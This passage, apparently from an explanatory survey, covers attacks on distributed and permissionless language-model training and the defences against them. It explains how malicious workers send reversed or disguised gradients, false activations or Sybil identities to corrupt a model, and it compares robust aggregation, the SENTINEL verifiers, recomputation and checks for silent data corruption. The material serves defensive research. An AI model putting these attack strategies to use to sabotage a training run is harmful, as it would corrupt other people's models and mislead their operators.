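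On ResNet-18, the directional attack lowered Muon from 88.1% to 30.4% and AdamW from 66.7% to 17.2%. Muon still scored higher but lost more points, and the paper draws no conclusion from this case about which optimiser is more sensitive.

Another test largely removes Muon's head start by starting both updates from the same trained model. It ran 200 more rounds of training from ten such ResNet-18 models, with Muon and with a version of normalised SGD that normalises each layer separately.

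| Update | No attack | Directional | Reversed, × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised per layer | 90.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| Muon | 91.4% | 83.7% | 85.0% |

Muon lost 0.8 points less accuracy under the directional attack, a difference that could be due to chance, and 1.9 points less under the reversed gradients. This is better evidence about Muon's geometry than the earlier comparisons, and it suggests a real but small benefit. Both updates also lost far less accuracy than in runs under attack from the start, although Muon's learning rate was ten times lower here.

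The pattern was similar for a language model with 38 million parameters, trained on short children's stories by seven honest workers and two Byzantine ones. The directional attack raised its perplexity per byte (lower means better text prediction) from 1.875 to 1.938 for Muon and from 2.268 to 2.358 for AdamW, nearly the same proportion. SGD went from 5.04 to 7.03, but its best learning rate was the largest one tried, so better tuning might have helped.

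### An attacker that queries the aggregator

The strongest test in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* lets the attacker try out its messages before sending them. In each round, the attacker sees the honest momentum and prepares four candidates: directional shifts of two strengths, a version of the stronger shift that varies between the Byzantine workers, and the honest mean times −5. It runs the server's geometric median on each candidate, using the same random pairing the server is about to use. It then sends the candidate whose aggregate has the smallest inner product with the honest mean.

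This attacker knows more than the one Gorbunov and colleagues assume, whose attacker cannot predict the random choices. The test trained ResNet-18 with Muon on 20 honest and five Byzantine workers, with six runs.

| Rule | No attack | Under the query attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 88.7% | 10.0% |
| Geometric median | 88.1% | 36.5% |

With averaging, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, even though the attacker had tuned its choice against the geometric median. The reversed candidate alone explains this, because it turns the average into −0.2 times the honest mean, as in the ten-worker example with c = 5, and Muon then takes a full-size step uphill.

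The geometric median reduced the accuracy loss by 27.0 points (95% interval 20.3 to 33.8). Accuracy still fell by 51.7 points under an attacker that compared only four candidates, and a wider search could do more damage. The paper therefore does not claim that Muon with a geometric median is secure in general.

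## Attacks and hardware faults in language model training

Most of the experiments described so far used models small enough for every worker to hold a complete copy. A large language model may not fit on one machine, so its workers exchange intermediate results as well as gradients. Training also uses so many chips for so long that some return wrong numbers. Some projects take a further risk by recruiting machines over the internet from strangers.

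### Public training runs

In a permissionless run, anyone with suitable hardware can join or leave without approval. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained this way on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Two earlier internet runs, INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) and Psyche Consilience (40 billion), admitted only approved participants.

When anyone can join a training run, it is harder to ensure that fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, because one person can register under many names (a Sybil attack). Gorbunov and colleagues propose that newcomers compute correct gradients for several consecutive steps before their contributions count. An attacker's influence then depends on its computing power rather than its number of identities. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes another open network,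 which relies on incentives, and lists malicious participants as an obstacle alongside limited memory and slow connections.

Each participant in Covenant-72B held the whole model on at least eight data-centre GPUs. It trained alone for 30 AdamW steps, then sent the total change in its parameters, compressed more than 146-fold. The participants averaged the selected changes and applied the result to their copies of the model. Each kept its own moment estimates, m and v, so a false message could affect the others' optimiser states only through the shared parameters.

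A validator chose which changes to include. Its main test, like Bant's, measured the loss on a small batch before and after applying a participant's change. It also compared the improvement in loss on the participant's assigned data with that on other data, and gave a negative score if the loss improved more on the other data. This discourages participants from copying each other's work. Finally, the system rescaled the changes relative to their median length. If ten changes then have equal length and two point in the opposite direction to the rest, the average keeps 60% of the honest step, however long the two false changes originally were.

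*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a permissionless run in which no participant held the whole model. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer GPUs, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. To prevent malicious behaviour, a central gatekeeper verified each participant's software package before letting the participant join. This check cannot detect a machine that runs the right program on a defective chip.

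Both runs produced models comparable to centrally trained ones. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, and the training loss in the Agora run closely followed that of a centralised reference run. But the final models could be good either because the safeguards stopped serious attackers or because there were none. Avraham and colleagues set out to study uneven hardware, failures and turnover, not sabotage.

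### How a pipeline spreads errors

Agora used pipeline parallelism, which divides the model's layers into consecutive stages and gives each worker one stage. In the forward pass, each worker sends its output activations to the next stage. In the backward pass, it receives the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations, uses it to compute the gradient of its own parameters, and sends the gradient with respect to its input back to the previous stage.

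Suppose a model multiplies its input by three weights in turn, each held by a different worker. The input and all the weights are 1, and the loss is half the square of the output. Without an attack, every activation and every weight's gradient is 1. If the second worker sends −3 instead of 1, the third worker's output is −3 and its weight's gradient is 9. An activation gradient of −3 then passes back through the second worker to the first, which computes a gradient of −3 for its own weight. The first and third workers are honest and compute correctly, but the second worker's false activation makes both their gradients wrong.

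Robust aggregation cannot repair false activations, because copies of the same stage process different batches and the median of their activations is not a correct activation for any batch. Applying a robust rule to the parameter gradients afterwards may not help, because false activations can corrupt most of those gradients. In Agora, each batch passed through seven stages. If 10% of the workers at every stage sent false messages at every step, and the system routed batches at random, 52% of the batches would pass through at least one malicious worker, so most of the gradients given to the robust rule would be false.

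Pipeline parallelism also leaves fewer copies of each stage to compare. If 128 workers form 16 stages with eight copies each, four malicious workers in one stage, or 3% of the total, are enough to remove its honest majority.

### SENTINEL

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), from Pluralis Research, which also built Agora, checks the messages between stages by routing them all through verifier nodes that the operator controls. For each stage, a verifier keeps running averages of the activations and the activation gradients, and uses four distance measures to compare each new message with them. It flags workers whose distances are unusual and bans those that deviate repeatedly or by an extreme amount. It also warns later verifiers when a batch is tainted, so that they do not blame honest workers for passing on errors.

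The method performed much worse without its running average when malicious workers sent outdated activations. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested a version that compared messages only with the average of the current step. In that test, 77% of the workers it flagged were honest, and the final loss was 6.25, compared with 3.83 for the full method.

The method assumes a weaker attacker than most of the theory does:

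- Fewer than half of the workers at each stage are malicious.
- The verifiers, and the workers in the first and last stages, are honest.
- Training begins with honest workers only, while the verifiers build up their averages.
- Workers behave honestly when they average their parameter gradients, unless a separate defence protects that step.

Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment of workers makes an honest majority likely at every stage if each stage has enough copies. With 16 stages and 64 copies of each, their formula allows 294 malicious workers out of 1,024 at 95% confidence. With eight copies of each, or 128 workers in total, the formula gives no guarantee. If a quarter of those 128 workers are malicious, the chance that at least one stage loses its honest majority under random assignment is more than 80%. The experiments avoided this problem by fixing the malicious share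 of each stage in advance.

The main tests trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model for 5,000 steps with AdamW, using 128 workers. Two of the eight copies of each stage were malicious, and a quarter of the malicious workers were active at a time. Some sent messages unrelated to the input, such as constants or random numbers. Others distorted the correct message, repeated an old one, or, as in ALIE, sent values close to the normal range. The table shows the final validation loss, which was 3.82 without an attack.

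| False message | In activations, no verifier | In activations, SENTINEL | In activation gradients, no verifier | In activation gradients, SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.83 |
| Random values | 7.78 | 3.83 | 9.60 | 3.82 |
| Message from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Values close to the normal range | 7.68 | 3.83 | 4.18 | 3.94 |

A model that guessed uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would have a loss of 11.76. Zeros did much less harm in the backward pass, probably because they only shrink the averaged gradients of the earlier stages, and AdamW largely cancels changes of scale. Dolatabadi and colleagues add that false activations affect all the later stages and, through the loss, the whole backward pass, whereas false activation gradients affect only the earlier stages.

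They also compared detection with damage in more than 75 attack set-ups. They measured detection by the F1 score, which is high only if most flagged workers are malicious and most malicious workers are flagged. Attacks that raised the loss sharply generally had high F1 scores, and those the verifiers missed did less damage. For example, in the main test the verifiers entirely missed four of the twelve attacks on activation gradients, and the loss in those runs ended between 3.89 and 3.99.

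This fits their convergence theorem, in which attackers who stay below the detection threshold leave an error floor proportional to that threshold. However, the theorem covers SGD with momentum and a fixed threshold, while the experiments used AdamW and an adaptive threshold. The runs were also short, so small errors had little time to add up.

In a harder test, three of the eight copies at each stage were malicious, and all the attackers started at once, using different attacks. SENTINEL caught 92% of the attackers, but about a sixth of the workers it flagged were honest. The loss ended at 3.83. The largest run used 176 workers and a model with about 4 billion parameters. The verifiers caught only 69% of the malicious workers in that run, but the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. In another test, with a model of 1.2 billion parameters and outdated activations, most of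 the flagged workers were honest.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also replaced the averaging of parameter gradients with Krum or Bulyan, and the final losses were 3.87 and 3.88, respectively. SENTINEL can therefore run alongside such rules, but the experiment doesn't test their robustness because the malicious workers attacked only the messages between stages. Also, with three of eight workers Byzantine, neither rule meets the condition for its guarantee.

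The trusted verifiers are cheap because they can run on the trainer nodes, which already route batches between stages and need no GPU. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that such a node costs $0.15 per hour, compared with $1.21 for a GPU worker. They assume that the operator runs the trainers and leave volunteer trainers to future work. In Agora, the gatekeeper admits trainers as well as workers, so an operator who wanted to use SENTINEL there would have to control some of the trainers itself.

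### Verification by recomputation

Another way to check a worker is to repeat its calculation on a second machine. Repeating everything catches every false message but halves the training speed. Gorbunov and colleagues avoid most of this slowdown by checking workers at random and banning those that fail. Between checks, they limit the damage by combining gradients with centred clipping instead of plain averaging.

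In one experiment, 16 workers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Seven were malicious and began attacking at step 1,000, using sign flipping, large vectors in a random direction, label flipping, outdated gradients, IPM or ALIE. With strong clipping and one validator per step, training recovered from every attack except ALIE. With two validators, which together used an eighth of the computing power, it recovered from ALIE too. The system usually banned all the attackers within 150 steps. Without an attack, the method with strong clipping lowered the final accuracy by 0.6 points. Centred clipping alone, the median and the geometric median failed under most of the attacks, although they used a trusted server.

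Recomputation also catches label flipping, because the validator uses the correct public labels. It relies on public data, so it does not suit federated learning.

Gorbunov and colleagues also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, with LAMB, an adaptive optimiser similar to Adam. Seven of the 16 machines were again malicious. Some attacks raised the loss considerably, but the model recovered much faster than if training had restarted. The test left out the ALIE and IPM attacks, which would require the attackers to exchange extra messages at every step.

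Banning also changes the convergence theory. To reach a gradient norm of ε, the method needs a number of steps of order

LΔ/ε² + LΔσ²/(nε⁴) + n²δσ²/(mε²),

where m is the number of workers checked per step. The second term comes from ordinary gradient noise and the third from the attack. Halving ε multiplies the second by 16 but the third only by four, because the attackers can send a limited number of false messages before a validator catches them.

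Suppose there are 16 workers, seven of them Byzantine, with one check per step and σ = LΔ = 1. Ignoring constants, for ε = 0.1 the noise term is 625 steps and the attack term is 11,200. For ε = 0.01, the noise term is 6.25 million steps and the attack term is 1.12 million. With worker momentum and centred clipping but no bans, the attack term would also grow as 1/ε⁴, so it would never become negligible compared with the noise term.

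These results cover data parallelism, where every validator holds the whole model. Extending the method to pipeline parallelism would require a validator that holds the same stage and receives the same activations as the worker it checks.

### Silent data corruption

A defective chip can return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, or about one every nine days, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. These figures leave out any corruption that nobody noticed.

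For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues borrowed 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed tests. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using a compiler that made the calculations exactly repeatable, so that any difference came from the faulty hardware. On the worst machine, about 3% of the attention outputs were wrong, while others made no mistakes in this test. Errors often came in bursts, and some values on one machine were wrong by a factor of trillions.

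The gradients were much less affected. When Ma and colleagues reset the parameters to the correct values after every step, the gradient error never exceeded 5.1% of the length of the correct gradient. Under the earlier bound for SGD, an error of that size weakens the convergence guarantee by only about 0.3%.

In longer pre-training runs without these resets, the loss on all 15 machines stayed nearly identical to the loss on the healthy machine, but the weights drifted away from the correct ones. Most machines drifted at similar rates even though their error rates were very different. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors push training onto a different path and that the shape of the loss surface then determines how fast the paths separate.

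Hardware faults can change the course of training without making the resulting model less accurate. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the one from a healthy machine. On the CosmosQA benchmark, these models typically answered about 5% of questions differently from the healthy machine's model, while changing the order of the training data altered 6.7% of answers.

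But on some machines the loss suddenly spiked during fine-tuning. It usually recovered, but on one machine the spike came near the end of the run, and the model's test accuracy on CosmosQA was zero, compared with 90.8% for the model fine-tuned on the healthy machine. A normal training loss is therefore weak evidence that the hardware is healthy.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into small language models to find out which faults cause lasting harm. In the forward pass, errors in the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which tokens attend to which, hardly changed the loss at first but did the most damage by the end. Errors in most other parts raised the loss more at first, but later training mostly reversed the increase. A detector that looks only for loss spikes would therefore miss the more harmful errors.

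In the backward pass, the location of a fault mattered less than the size of the gradient. Flipping one bit of a number's exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by a power of two, which can be 65,536 or more, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. Small gradients have more zeros in their exponents, so faults are more likely to enlarge them. TrainSDC multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update. This puts more ones in the exponents during the backward pass, so more of the faults shrink the gradient.

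TrainSDC also computes the queries and keys twice and monitors the size of the other activations. If a check fails, it repeats the training step. Xia and colleagues tested it on models with 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, injecting faults 813 times in runs of 814 steps. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, unprotected training diverged, even with gradient clipping. With TrainSDC, the final loss was only about 0.0006 above that of a fault-free run. TrainSDC lengthened each step by 1.7% for the larger model and 6.8% for the smaller one. A detector based on the AdamW fault-injection study by Altenbernd and colleagues also prevented divergence, but the gap between its final loss and the fault-free loss was six to nine times as large as TrainSDC's, and it lengthened each step by 11% to 12%.

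These tests covered only transient faults, which do not recur when the machine repeats the calculation. A permanently defective chip could produce the same error both times.

### Random faults and deliberate attacks

Random faults don't adapt to a defence or coordinate with each other, so defences that need less computation can work against them. Xia and colleagues have a machine check itself by running a calculation twice, since a transient fault is unlikely to affect both runs in the same way. A malicious worker could falsely report that its two results matched, so checking for an attack requires another machine and checks chosen in a way the worker can't predict. Ma and colleagues recommend a second machine even for faults. They suggest an extra copy of the model that repeats a different worker's calculations at each step, because lighter checks on matrix multiplications did not detect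 the faults reliably.

Recomputing work on another machine requires honest machines to agree exactly, especially if they compare hashes, as in the method of Gorbunov and colleagues. Ma and colleagues needed a special compiler to get exact agreement even within one provider's fleet. Exact agreement would be harder in a run like Agora, where volunteers contribute many kinds of consumer GPU.

Collusion further increases the redundant computation needed. When three machines perform the same calculation, two can outvote one that has a random fault, but two malicious machines that return the same false result can also outvote the honest one. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, note that recovering every correct gradient by voting requires 2b + 1 copies of each task when b workers are Byzantine, so three colluding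 workers would require seven copies. They use fewer copies and look for workers that disagree with many others. Their method detects all the faulty workers if they act independently at random. Against colluding workers, it guarantees only a limit on the share of corrupted gradients.
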